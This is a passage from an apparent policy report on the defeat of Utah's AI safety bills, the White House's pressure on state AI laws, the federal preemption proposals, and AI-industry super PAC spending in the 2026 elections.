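The leaders did want another of Fiefia's bills that session, HB 438, the Companion Chatbot Safety Act, but it still failed. It covered chatbots designed to simulate an ongoing emotional or social relationship with the user. According to Better Utah's summary, the final version would have required companies to stop these chatbots from encouraging suicide or self-harm and to direct users who expressed such thoughts to crisis services. For minors, companies would also have had to block harmful content, give parents controls, and remind the child every three hours that the chatbot was not human. An earlier version had required the reminder every hour. Fines would have been up to $2,500 per violation, compared with $1 million for a first violation of HB 286.

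The memo did not slow HB 438 in the House. A House committee backed it 8–1 on February 12, the date on the memo, and the full House passed it 68–1 on February 20, less than a week after Axios made the memo public. Schultz had said the House would "for sure" move it forward. In the Senate, Cullimore sponsored it and a committee approved it 5–1. But the full Senate rejected it on March 5. It received 12 of the 15 votes it needed to pass, with 15 senators opposed and two absent.

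Neither Cabrera nor KSL reported any White House objection to HB 438. According to Citizen Portal's *Votes at a glance* (2026), an AI-written summary of that day's session, opponents warned that the bill's definition of a companion chatbot could cover education and mental health tools. The version senators rejected, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), is time-stamped 7:35 that evening, so they had at most a few hours to read it. The session ended the next day, which left little time to settle the matter.

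Some senators may have become wary of any AI bill after seeing how the White House treated HB 286, but they still supported other technology bills. On the day they rejected HB 438, they voted 29–0 for amendments to Utah's law on app stores and age verification. A day earlier they had passed HB 276 by 23–3, and the House approved their changes 66–0. Representative Ariel Defay, the Republican who sponsored HB 276, had worked on it with the state's AI office and the industry. She said it required large platforms to get a person's consent before anyone generates an intimate image of them, and to disclose how an image has been altered. The governor had signed it by March 24, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026). The White House had little reason to object to HB 276, since Trump had signed a federal law against nonconsensual deepfakes the year before.

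The House also voted 69–0 for HB 320, which dealt with the state's AI policy office and its "learning laboratory," where companies test products under state supervision. The bill changed the laboratory's stated goal from encouraging AI "development" to "responsible deployment," according to Better Utah. Cullimore was also its Senate sponsor.

Utah's Republicans were therefore willing to regulate AI after the memo, as long as they were regulating particular uses of it. This supports the leaders' explanation for dropping HB 286, though it also suits the White House, which had objected to the one bill aimed at frontier developers. HB 438 was narrower and had the majority leader's support but could not get 15 votes, so HB 286 might have failed in the Senate even without the White House's objection.

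### Protests in Utah

Jennie DeSerio, who grew up in Ogden, Utah, led a group of bereaved parents who asked the state's leaders to revive HB 286. Her 16-year-old son died by suicide in Arkansas in 2022 after TikTok showed him a stream of videos about suicide. *‘Social Media Murdered My Son’* (Mitchell, 2026) puts the number of parents in the group at ten, while the Deseret News put it at nine. They wrote to Cox, Schultz, Cullimore and the Senate president, urging them to "stand up to David Sacks." They said the officials in Washington had been unwilling to meet the families or discuss the bill on its merits, and "have not earned the authority to kill it."

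Many of the harms the parents described, including sextortion, cyberbullying and fentanyl sales, came from social media, and HB 286 would not have addressed most of them. The parents argued that social media companies had never had to disclose what they knew about the dangers to children, and that legislators were about to repeat the mistake with AI. This is a good argument for a transparency law in particular, and most of the bill's other supporters did not offer one. Because a grieving mother can appear in a campaign advertisement, the parents also made the political danger to the White House more concrete than any poll did.

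In response, a White House spokesperson told Mitchell that Trump had called for a national framework that "protects children" and that officials were having productive conversations with state leaders, but did not defend the memo. Mitchell also reported that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had not taken an official position against the bill, although the parents blamed Sacks for the administration's opposition. The letter did not change the outcome in Utah, where Schultz said the following week that the bill would probably not get a floor vote.

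Cox was the most prominent Utah Republican to object. On February 19, a week after the date on the memo, he told a Politico event in Washington that "regulation should be left to the states," KUER reported. He accepted that developing AI models was part of the competition with China, but said that "once you start selling sexualized chatbots to kids in my state," he would get involved and the Supreme Court would back him. He also called it "common sense" to use the technology for people's benefit while regulating it, according to Nextgov's *Republican governor asserts states’ right to legislate AI* (2026).

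Cox, a sitting Republican governor, clearly defended state authority in Washington, but his remarks were a weaker defense of HB 286. His example was a product that the bill did not ban. He also treated model development as a matter of competition with China, which came close to accepting the main argument against the bill's public safety plans. Neither KUER nor Nextgov quotes him calling on the legislature to pass the bill.

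### The legislators' letter

The widest protest came from outside Utah. On March 3, more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states wrote to Trump asking him to ease the pressure on Utah and other states, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They cited the child-safety exemption in Trump's own executive order and described state bills on transparency and "youth safeguards" as targeted and pragmatic. They also warned that efforts to discourage such laws "risk infringing on states' rights," a principle they said conservatives had long defended. The signers presented their bills as consistent with Trump's goals and made their criticism in terms his supporters would find hard to dismiss.

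The letter came too late for HB 286, which the House sent back to the Rules Committee that same day. Its signers were a little over 1% of the country's roughly 4,000 Republican state legislators, or between two and three per state in the states they came from. Legislators who agreed with the White House had no letter to sign, and those who were afraid of the White House had a good reason not to sign this one. The letter shows that some Republicans in many states were willing to criticize the administration by name, but not how many shared their view.

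Lawmakers could sign without defying the White House. Thad Claggett, an Ohio representative who signed, was reworking a bill that would deny AI systems legal personhood. He told Axios that states would "continue to work" while Congress struggled, but also that he would ask the White House for its input once his bill was ready. A much larger group, 203 lawmakers, signed a June 16 letter against a federal freeze on state AI laws. But they had also chosen to sign, and opposing a freeze in general is easier than voting for a bill that the president's staff has singled out.

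Some Republicans continued with their own bills. Tracy Pennycuick, a Pennsylvania state senator who sponsored a chatbot safety bill, told NPR she was only "mildly interested" in what the federal government was doing because it took too long. Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator, agreed with the White House that a patchwork of laws was undesirable, but wanted states to keep their powers until Congress passed something strong. Both were more concerned about the lack of a federal law than about the memo. Pennycuick's bill dealt with chatbots that encourage self-harm or violence, and the White House said it had never told a state not to enact that kind of rule.

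### Nebraska, Tennessee and Florida

The White House was more willing to bargain in other Republican-led states than it had been in Utah. Republican state senators Tanya Storer of Nebraska and Ken Yager of Tennessee had introduced bills that originally resembled the California and New York laws on frontier developers. Yager's bill also included protections for younger users, which made it the most similar to HB 286. Axios reported in April that White House officials had contacted lawmakers in both states to push for changes, and that legislators had narrowed both bills to chatbots.

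Yager told a committee on April 7 that his bill "was amended at the suggestion of the White House," after a phone call that morning. He said it no longer regulated a company "simply because they are a frontier developer" and now covered "only chatbots." There is no comparable statement from Storer, who did not respond to Axios, so the evidence that the White House caused the change is stronger in Tennessee than in Nebraska. A source familiar with the matter described the contacts as part of broader conversations with state officials about the president's priorities, but others considered them inappropriate pressure.

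Legislators in these states gave up the rules on catastrophic risk, and the White House accepted state rules on chatbots before Congress had passed any. White House officials could have offered Fiefia a similar deal in February, but they told him that nothing he did would satisfy them. They may have learned from the reaction in Utah, or Yager may have been readier than Fiefia to cut his bill. Either way, a Republican legislator who went along with the White House in April could still tell voters that he was protecting children from chatbots.

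In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis disagreed with the White House and backed an "AI Bill of Rights" with more than a dozen provisions on consumer protection, child safety and developers' responsibilities. The state Senate passed it in early March, but House Speaker Daniel Perez, who agreed with the White House, refused to bring it to the floor. DeSantis's office declined to comment to Axios on the bill's future.

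A separate Florida bill on companion chatbots, SB 1344, would have required companies to set up user accounts and check users' ages. It failed in the state Senate on March 13, according to Bill Sponsor's *Companion Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* (2026), which gives no reason. Like HB 438, it failed despite its focus on children, and there is no sign that the White House was responsible.

Chatbot bills did better elsewhere. By June, both Republican-led and Democratic-led states had passed laws restricting how chatbots interact with people, especially children, according to Fortune (2026). The White House therefore seems to have influenced what Republican states regulated more than whether they regulated AI at all.

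Illinois is the main exception. Its Republican legislators joined Democrats in voting almost unanimously for a bill on frontier developers, despite a threat from Trump. They risked less than Fiefia's colleagues would have, because Democrats control the Illinois legislature and could have passed the bill without them. Still, they could have voted no with little risk, and they instead supported the kind of law that the White House had been trying to stop.

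### Resistance before and after the memo

Republican officials resisted the administration on state AI regulation well before anyone in Washington objected to HB 286. In 2025, Fiefia wrote to Utah's US senators opposing the proposed ten-year ban on such regulation, and House Republican leaders joined him, according to FOX 13 News' *Utah lawmakers break with Trump, oppose AI moratorium in 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Cox and 16 other Republican governors made a similar appeal to Congress in a letter published by the Republican Governors Association, which also praised Trump's budget bill. In December, before Trump signed his executive order, Cox called for a different one "focused on human flourishing," according to KSL's *Some Utah Republicans push back on Trump's order on AI regulation*.

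This makes it hard to attribute the protests of 2026 to the memo. Most of the best-known objectors held the same view a year earlier, and the memo gave them something specific to object to. The 2025 letters also suggest that the later ones are weak evidence of willingness to resist the White House. The governors of Nebraska, Tennessee, Louisiana and Missouri signed the letter to Congress, but in 2026 legislators in those four states either narrowed their AI bills or let them stall after the White House objected. In 2025, Utah's House leaders defended the right of states to regulate AI, but they later did not bring HB 286 to a vote.

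In an open letter on September 14, Cox asked for more than he had in February. He called on Congress to require AI companies to report safety incidents, protect employees who raise concerns, and submit their most advanced models to independent evaluation, according to KSL's *Utah governor calls on Congress to create 'framework' for AI safety*. The first two were central parts of HB 286, and the third went further than Fiefia had. Cox said he was not asking for a moratorium. Trump wrote the same day that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT," and that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against the technology.

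Cox's disagreement with Trump was unusually direct for a governor and a president of the same party. Other Republican governors were also joining Democrats in urging federal guardrails (Gehrke, 2026, *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*). Cox explained his letter by pointing to recent events, above all a cyberattack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Several heads of AI companies had also just called for a slowdown. These events probably did far more than a seven-month-old memo to change what Cox was willing to say.

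Cox also addressed his demands to Congress, which the White House had always said should set the rules, but he and the White House disagreed about how strict those rules should be and what they should leave to the states. *Governor Cox Calls On AI Framework* (Huntsman, 2026) reports that Cox wanted Utah's existing framework to serve as a "national floor" and not a ceiling. In November, the National Governors Association, which represents governors of both parties, proposed that a federal framework address national risks while states protect consumers, workers and children, according to *‘Humans must stay in control’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Under that arrangement, Utah could have kept HB 286's child protection plan and left catastrophic risk to Washington.

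## What the White House did next on child safety and state AI laws

On March 20, 2026, two weeks after HB 286 died, the White House published its plan for a national AI law. The first of its seven parts was about children. Trump had ordered the recommendations in December, so the timing is only weak evidence that officials were trying to repair the damage from Utah. The plan's content is better evidence of whether they saw a political danger, especially whether it gave states more room to protect children than officials had offered before the memo.

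### The March framework

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks Congress to give parents control over their children's privacy settings, screen time and exposure to content. AI services that minors are likely to use would have to check users' ages, perhaps by asking a parent, and include features that reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm. The framework also asks Congress to confirm that existing limits on collecting children's data apply to AI training and targeted advertising.

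Some of this went further than HB 286, which exempted smaller companies and did not require age checks or particular safety features. But the White House also told Congress to avoid "open-ended liability" and ambiguous standards about permissible content. It was therefore cautious about making AI companies liable for harms to children, one of the most popular ideas in the polls.

The White House recommended that Congress preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens." States could still decide where data centers go, set rules for their own use of AI, and enforce "laws of general applicability" against AI companies, including laws to protect children. They could not regulate AI development, unduly burden the use of AI for otherwise lawful activities, or penalize developers for crimes that other people commit with their models.

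A generally applicable law binds everyone, not just AI companies. The White House's example is a ban on child sexual abuse material, including AI-generated images. The child protection plan in HB 286 applied only to AI companies, so the exemption for generally applicable laws would not cover it. The December order had exempted more, because it told Trump's advisers not to propose preempting "State AI laws" on child safety. The White House therefore narrowed its written promise a month after critics accused it of breaking the original one.

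MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) reads the framework less strictly, reporting that the administration asked Congress not to preempt state rules protecting children from harmful chatbot interactions. The child protection plan might also survive without an exemption, since Congress would preempt only unduly burdensome laws and the White House did not define an undue burden. Utah could argue that the requirement is not unduly burdensome because companies would write their own plans. Opponents could answer that "severe emotional distress" is the kind of vague standard the White House disliked.

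The public safety plan would almost certainly not survive, because its rules on testing models and on companies' internal use of them are hard to separate from regulating development. The White House wanted to keep states from regulating AI development because of its "key foreign policy and national security implications," much the same concern that Utah's legislative leaders had cited. It did not ask Congress for a federal version of the plan. It recommended only that national security agencies have the expertise to understand frontier models and make plans for any concerns, partly by consulting the developers.

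### The Great American AI Act

Members of Congress were more willing to regulate frontier developers. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act with two more members from each party. The 269-page draft would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, a provision that had already brought Trahan significant criticism, according to Roll Call (2026).

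*Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, says the freeze would cover laws "specifically targeting" the development of AI models, but not generally applicable laws, common-law remedies or laws on how people use or deploy AI. In exchange, Congress would impose much of HB 286's public safety plan nationally. Like HB 286, the draft has a $500 million revenue threshold, 15-day and 24-hour reporting deadlines, and double back pay for whistleblowers who suffer retaliation. It adds outside audits and fines of up to $1 million a day.

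A stricter federal plan would therefore have replaced Utah's public safety plan. The White House did not propose this, however. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been skeptical of any approach that placed strict requirements on companies.

The child protection plan would probably have survived as a rule on deployment, since it dealt with chatbots already in public use. But Obernolte's summary lists no separate exemption for laws protecting minors, and HB 286 required companies to publish child-safety assessments before putting a new model into a chatbot. A company could have argued in court that this requirement regulated development. Fiefia evidently saw this risk. The June letter against the freeze, which he and 202 other lawmakers signed, warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court,"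 according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

A poll in Obernolte's district suggests why an explicit exemption might have helped him. Of 866 likely voters, 53% said they would be less likely to back a candidate who supported "watering down" chatbot protections, and 43% said the same about weakening California's laws on catastrophic risk, according to the Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026). Both figures are probably too high, because the group was campaigning against the draft and few people favor watering down a protection. The ten-point gap between them is more informative, though the wording may have affected it too.

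### The FRONTIER Act

The draft also drew opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). On July 23, the draft's sponsors introduced a narrower bill drawn from it, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), Baeza Garcia reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026).

The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses HB 286's computing threshold and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk, but it would give the government far more power than Fiefia proposed. The commerce secretary could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk for up to 45 days, then for renewable 90-day periods.

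Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- disclosing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks
- submitting to outside audits of that work
- reporting safety incidents to the government

Section 9(c) would let states keep some powers, including the power to pass laws "specifically relating to the protection of minors" from harms caused by the use of AI, such as rules on self-harm content, age verification and parental controls. Unlike the White House's exemption, this clause covers laws written only for AI. Section 9 has no end date, so its limits on state power would be permanent instead of lasting three years.

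The three proposals would have treated HB 286 differently:

| Part of HB 286 | White House framework | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child protection plan | Unclear | Probably survives | Survives |
| Reports of harm to children | Unclear | Probably survives | Survives |
| Public safety plan | Falls | Falls | Falls, at least the duty to publish it |
| Reports of catastrophic incidents | Probably falls | Probably falls | Falls |
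| Whistleblower protections | Unclear | Unclear | Probably survive, since Section 9 does not list them |

The word "new" in Section 9(b) makes it unclear whether the section applies to older state laws. California could argue that SB 53 imposes no new obligations because companies already comply with it, but Utah could not make that argument about HB 286, which it had not yet passed.

Neither proposal has become law. Broadband Breakfast was still calling the Great American AI Act a discussion draft on November 29. The House referred the narrower bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action as of early September. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Bills that Congress does not pass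 by early January 2027 will expire.

The sponsors may also be changing their approach to state laws. Broadband Breakfast reported that, according to a summary Trahan released on November 19, the bill would allow state laws that are more protective. That conflicts with Section 9(b) as introduced. If the final bill allowed such laws, Utah might be able to pass all of HB 286.

### Bills about children only

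Bills that dealt only with children advanced more easily. The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act, which would set national standards for companion chatbots, though MultiState cautioned that it could preempt state chatbot laws. In August another Senate committee approved four children's online safety bills, including protections against AI chatbots. The House had already passed its own package, which several senators called "toothless," according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

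Republicans close to the dispute were also writing such bills. Senator John Curtis of Utah introduced one on chatbots and children in June with Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, drafted a bill that promised "one federal rulebook for AI" and would also make developers legally responsible for taking care to avoid harm and require chatbot safeguards for minors, Biometric Update reported. A Republican could therefore support the president's call for a national standard and still vote to protect children. This made opposition to HB 286 easier to defend, but only if Congress eventually passed such a bill.

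### From "hoax" to "guardrails" and back

Trump said little about children when he spoke about AI in the fall. On September 14, after several heads of AI companies had called for a slowdown, he called the idea that AI would take over the world or destroy humanity a "HOAX," according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He asked why business leaders would want regulation that could bankrupt them. He also phoned a technology conference in Los Angeles and told the audience that "the robots will not be taking over," according to Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026).

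An Associated Press story carried by ABC News described AI as a growing political liability, but seven weeks before an election, Trump blamed Democrats for stoking panic about AI and grouped it with the Russia investigation and his impeachments. A president worried about AI's unpopularity would not be expected to talk this way. Trump may have thought presenting AI safety as a partisan attack would keep Republicans on his side. But he was criticizing fear of human extinction, so he could still have supported protections for children without contradicting himself.

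Trump sounded more open to AI guardrails after the midterms. In an interview that CBS broadcast on November 8, five days after the election, he said, "I don't mind guardrails," and was open to working on them with Democrats, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). He added that he did not want rules to leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. The interview also covered Republican losses in the midterms, according to CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026), but Reuters did not report that the losses had changed his mind. Reuters also said it was unclear what safeguards he would accept.

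The change of tone also did not last. On November 19, Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation," Bloomberg reported, although he also said that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management. The two remarks are consistent if he meant he would accept light rules, which had been the White House's position in March, before the elections.

David Sacks also gave little sign of retreating. The Deseret News was calling him the "former AI czar" by June, but Basu still called him Trump's "influential AI adviser" in September. This suggests that his departure from the role was not much of a concession to the Utah campaigners who had made him their main target. That month Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the alarm about AI was a coordinated "psyop" tied to election season. He saw that the issue was political, but he attributed the alarm to the administration's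 opponents rather than to voters.

### Concessions, or the price of preemption

The framework's section on children probably continued earlier policy rather than conceding to the backlash in Utah. StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* notes that the administration had already made exceptions for some state child-safety rules in its July 2025 AI Action Plan and in the December order. It probably did so because it needed votes in Congress. The Senate had voted 99–1 in 2025 to remove the proposed ban on state AI regulation from the budget bill, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. After that defeat, the White House had to offer something in return for preemption, and protecting children was popular with both parties.

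This explanation also accounts for the narrower wording in March, when officials replaced an exemption for state AI laws with one for generally applicable laws. They are unlikely to have made that change to placate Utah's critics. But this does not mean that they ignored public opinion. They had little reason to exempt child safety at all unless they expected trouble from voters or legislators otherwise, so they probably recognized the political danger months before the memo.

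The White House's handling of a Tennessee chatbot bill is the best evidence that officials learned something from the dispute in Utah. In April they accepted the Tennessee bill after asking for changes, whereas in February they had told Utah's Senate majority leader that HB 286 was unfixable. A chatbot law is not generally applicable, so officials tolerated more in practice than they had promised to protect in the framework.

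The White House may have tolerated much more, though accounts conflict. StateScoop reports that the amended Tennessee bill still required large AI companies to publish plans for catastrophic risks as well as for child safety, which would make it very similar to HB 286. It also reports that Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, which had lobbied for HB 286, told a state advisory council that the Tennessee bill incorporated the White House's feedback. But Doris had good reason to present the bill as having the administration's approval, and its sponsor, Senator Yager, had said that the amended version covered "only chatbots." Yager is more likely to be right about what the White House accepted, because he was describing changes he had made at its suggestion.

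## AI super PAC spending in 2026

While members of Congress argued over how far to override state AI laws, technology executives and investors were spending heavily to influence the congressional elections, mainly through super PACs. These committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. AI-focused super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats during the 2026 election cycle, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). That was about 2% of the roughly $4 billion in outside spending on congressional races that PaidForPolitics' *Did the money win?* (2026) counted in filings through November 13.

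The AI super PACs had good reason to learn which AI issues move voters, and one of the two largest networks favored the kind of safeguards in HB 286. If opposing such rules could lose Republicans votes, that network could have raised the issue in its ads. In Utah, its ads instead featured Trump's praise for the candidate it supported.

### Leading the Future

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed the launch of Leading the Future in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the $100 million network would help friendly candidates of both parties in state and national politics, and oppose politicians it considered obstacles to the industry. Leading the Future wants a single federal framework that overrides stricter state laws, as the White House did. Fortune wrote that the network would align with David Sacks's stance on regulation. The network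 has a Democratic arm, Think Big, and a Republican arm, American Mission. A third committee, Building the Future, began running ads for supporters of data centers in mid-October 2026.

By early December 2026, the network's super PACs had raised $80.8 million and spent $37.6 million on 50 federal races, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker that the writer Molly White builds from Federal Election Commission (FEC) filings. Half of the spending supported Republicans, 28% supported Democrats, and 22% opposed one Democrat, Alex Bores. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million, so four people supplied more than nine-tenths of the money raised.

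OpenAI did not contribute as a company. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, had helped set up Leading the Future, but in February he reportedly told employees that OpenAI wanted to keep control of its own political spending, according to Transformer.

The FEC filings don't show all of the network's funding. In April, Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). One affiliate, Build American AI, is a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by The Intercept, reports that the network also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog group alleges this broke federal disclosure rules.

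### Public First and Anthropic

Brad Carson, the former Democratic congressman who criticized the Utah memo, founded the rival network, Public First, with Chris Stewart, a Republican who represented Utah in the House until 2023. Carson runs its Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, and Stewart runs its Republican arm, Defending Our Values. The two PACs had spent $23.3 million on 14 federal races through October 22, 2026, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. Later filings and reports bring the total to about $24.5 million.

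Anthropic is the network's best-known backer. When it announced its $20 million gift to Public First Action, the nonprofit at the center of the network, it said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others paid to oppose AI regulation, according to an NPR report carried by WYSU (2026). Its critics suspect that it favors rules that would help its own business. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the nonprofit millions of dollars on condition that it not spend them on elections. Such a gift can still free other donors' money for campaign ads.

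The money behind those ads is hard to trace. Public First Action gave Defending Our Values about $7.9 million through September 30, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026), and gave Jobs and Democracy PAC nearly $10 million in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Those transfers equal almost three-quarters of what the network spent on federal races, and Public First Action does not have to disclose where that money came from. Some of the super PACs' other donors are public, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million.

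### Meta and state legislative races

Meta concentrated on state politics. In February 2026 it launched the Forge the Future Project to support Republicans and Making Our Tomorrow to support Democrats. Transformer reported that these two and Meta's two earlier committees had a combined budget of $65 million. They started in Illinois and Texas, where Meta faced opposition to its data center projects.

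Meta's two new committees had spent $1.6 million by March 6, according to *AI PAC Independent Expenditures* (2026), an anonymous tracker based on federal and state filings. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), from the same website, puts Meta's spending at $1.9 million by June 22. If those figures are right, Meta had spent about 3% of its budget by the day before Utah's primaries.

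Some of this money probably went to candidates for state legislatures, since Meta created the committees for state politics and both Illinois and Texas held legislative primaries in March. The congressional totals for the two larger networks do not cover state races, because candidates for state office report to their states, not the FEC. For example, Leading the Future put $5 million toward Republican Byron Donalds's campaign for governor of Florida, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026). The current governor, Ron DeSantis, had been a leading Republican supporter of state AI rules.

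News reports on AI political spending in Utah described it only in congressional races. The one known AI-related gift in a Utah legislative race was much smaller and came from the other side of the debate. The advocacy group Encode gave Doug Fiefia's campaign $10,000 before he introduced HB 286.

| Network | Best-known funders | Spending on races | Figures as of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | $37.6 million in 50 federal races | Early December 2026 |
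| Public First | Anthropic, its employees and undisclosed donors | $23.3 million in 14 federal races | October 22, 2026 |
| Meta's committees | Meta | $1.9 million | June 22, 2026 |

### Utah's congressional primaries

Both large networks were advertising in Utah by early June. The Deseret News reported on June 9 that Defending Our Values had just spent nearly $880,000 supporting Representative Celeste Maloy in the Republican primary for the 3rd District, and that Think Big had reserved $450,000 of television time for former Representative Ben McAdams in the Democratic primary for the 1st. In the final figures, Defending Our Values spent $998,739 on Maloy (as of December 1) and Think Big spent about $1.1 million on McAdams, for a total of roughly $2.1 million in the state.

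Maloy was a good fit for a network that wanted AI safeguards. After the White House opposed HB 286, she mediated between it and Utah's lawmakers. In a June 16 debate, she promoted her resistance to federal preemption, telling Republicans that "the feds aren't as nimble as the states are," according to the Deseret News. Public First explained its support for her by describing her as "someone who's worked the issue," according to Wieder's Los Angeles Times article *'I got crushed'*.

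Maloy had been Stewart's chief legal counsel in Congress and won his seat after he resigned. Stewart said his group had interviewed her about AI like any other candidate. Her opponent, former state representative Phil Lyman, wondered whether Stewart was "still really controlling that seat."

Lyman attacked Maloy for the AI money supporting her, telling the Deseret News, "You don't need to coordinate with someone to know they're buying your steak dinner." Yet he wanted the government to stay out of AI development, and he thought warnings about losing a race with China were a ploy to bring Chinese-style surveillance to the United States.

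A court-ordered map had created a 1st District that Kamala Harris would have won by 24 points. McAdams, a moderate who had voted to impeach Trump in 2019, faced three candidates to his left: state Senator Nate Blouin, tech policy advocate Liban Mohamed and attorney Michael Farrell. Blouin wanted a moratorium on new AI infrastructure and accused billionaires of trying to buy the seat. McAdams owned stock in a large data center under construction in the state.

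Maloy and McAdams both won on June 23; Axios reported McAdams's victory in *Former U.S. Rep. Ben McAdams wins Democratic primary for Utah's 1st District* (2026). According to a July article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, every candidate Public First had supported except Bores had won.

The AI money probably did not decide either race. Maloy was an incumbent who had outraised Lyman ten to one over the previous two months. But a little-known group, Keeping America Strong PAC, spent $300,000 against her at the last minute and posted a deepfake video of her on its website. McAdams was already well known, had raised nearly $2 million himself, and had another $1 million in support from New Democrat Majority, a group with no particular focus on AI, according to the Deseret News.

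### What the Utah ads said

Wieder found that both networks had mostly avoided mentioning AI in their ads. He reported that one ad from Defending Our Values told Republicans, "President Trump said it best, 'Celeste Maloy will never let you down.'" Neither he nor the Deseret News reported that any Utah ad mentioned children or HB 286. The committee also paid for mailers, including $41,548 worth in one filing (FEC, 2026), and some of those might have mentioned children or the bill.

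The committee promoted Stewart's candidate with a compliment from Trump, presumably because it expected Trump's approval to win more votes in a Republican primary than an appeal to parents about AI. Stewart told the Deseret News that regulating AI was "an 80/20 issue," meaning that about 80% of voters agreed with him, and named protecting children as one of his three main concerns. His candidate had also argued against the White House's position on state AI laws, in the state where the White House had just helped stop a bill.

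Public First held the popular position on AI and apparently still thought other subjects worked better. This is stronger evidence against an electoral backlash than silence from the industry's side would be, because many voters distrust AI, which gave Leading the Future an obvious reason to avoid the subject. Public First may have been wrong, and any issue would struggle to overcome a Trump endorsement in a Republican primary. But people spending nearly $1 million to help a candidate had more reason to choose an effective message than advocates telling a reporter that the White House would face a backlash.

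The ads also show why election results are weak evidence of voters' views on AI policy. Shaun Paddock, a Democratic voter in Murray, told the Deseret News that super PAC ads had filled her mailbox and Instagram feed and put her off McAdams. "I don't know who's bankrolling him but I'm over it," she said. She voted for Mohamed, but she did not know that some of the money came from people in the AI industry, so she could not have been voting against their views on state law.

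### Alex Bores and the most expensive AI race

The two networks openly fought over AI in only one primary, for New York's 12th Congressional District in Manhattan. Bores, a state assembly member and former data scientist at the software company Palantir, had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's counterpart to much of HB 286. Leading the Future wanted to defeat him, while Public First made electing him its biggest cause.

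Estimates of the spending differ because they include different groups. Sledge reports that the two networks spent $21.3 million, close to Citation Needed's total of $21.4 million ($8.2 million against Bores and $13.2 million for him). Fortune (2026) counted $27 million, including $19 million from all the super PACs that supported Bores because of AI safety. One of those was Dream NYC, whose largest donors were an Anthropic employee and an OpenAI employee, according to Wieder.

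Jobs and Democracy PAC told voters that Bores had seen "how dangerous unregulated AI could be" and had written a law to hold technology companies accountable. Leading the Future, a network funded by AI investors, responded by attacking Bores over support he had received from Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency fraudster, rather than by defending light regulation. It asked, "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?" The network had decided that its best argument against a sponsor of AI regulation was to express concern for children. That supports the polls showing that child protection is popular, but it also shows how easily the industry can use the issue itself.

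Bores lost on June 23 to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman. Leading the Future got the defeat it wanted, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so voters had not chosen an opponent of regulation. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs and the environment. Bores later told The Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

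The race may have persuaded donors that fighting openly over AI was damaging. But it can't show how Republicans would have reacted to HB 286, because it was a Democratic primary in Manhattan and both leading candidates favored AI safeguards.

### South Carolina, Colorado and Alabama

Leading the Future spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other general-election contest. Its committees spent $5.2 million supporting Republican Darline Graham, including money for her primary runoff, according to Citation Needed's early December total. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won, Stan reported.

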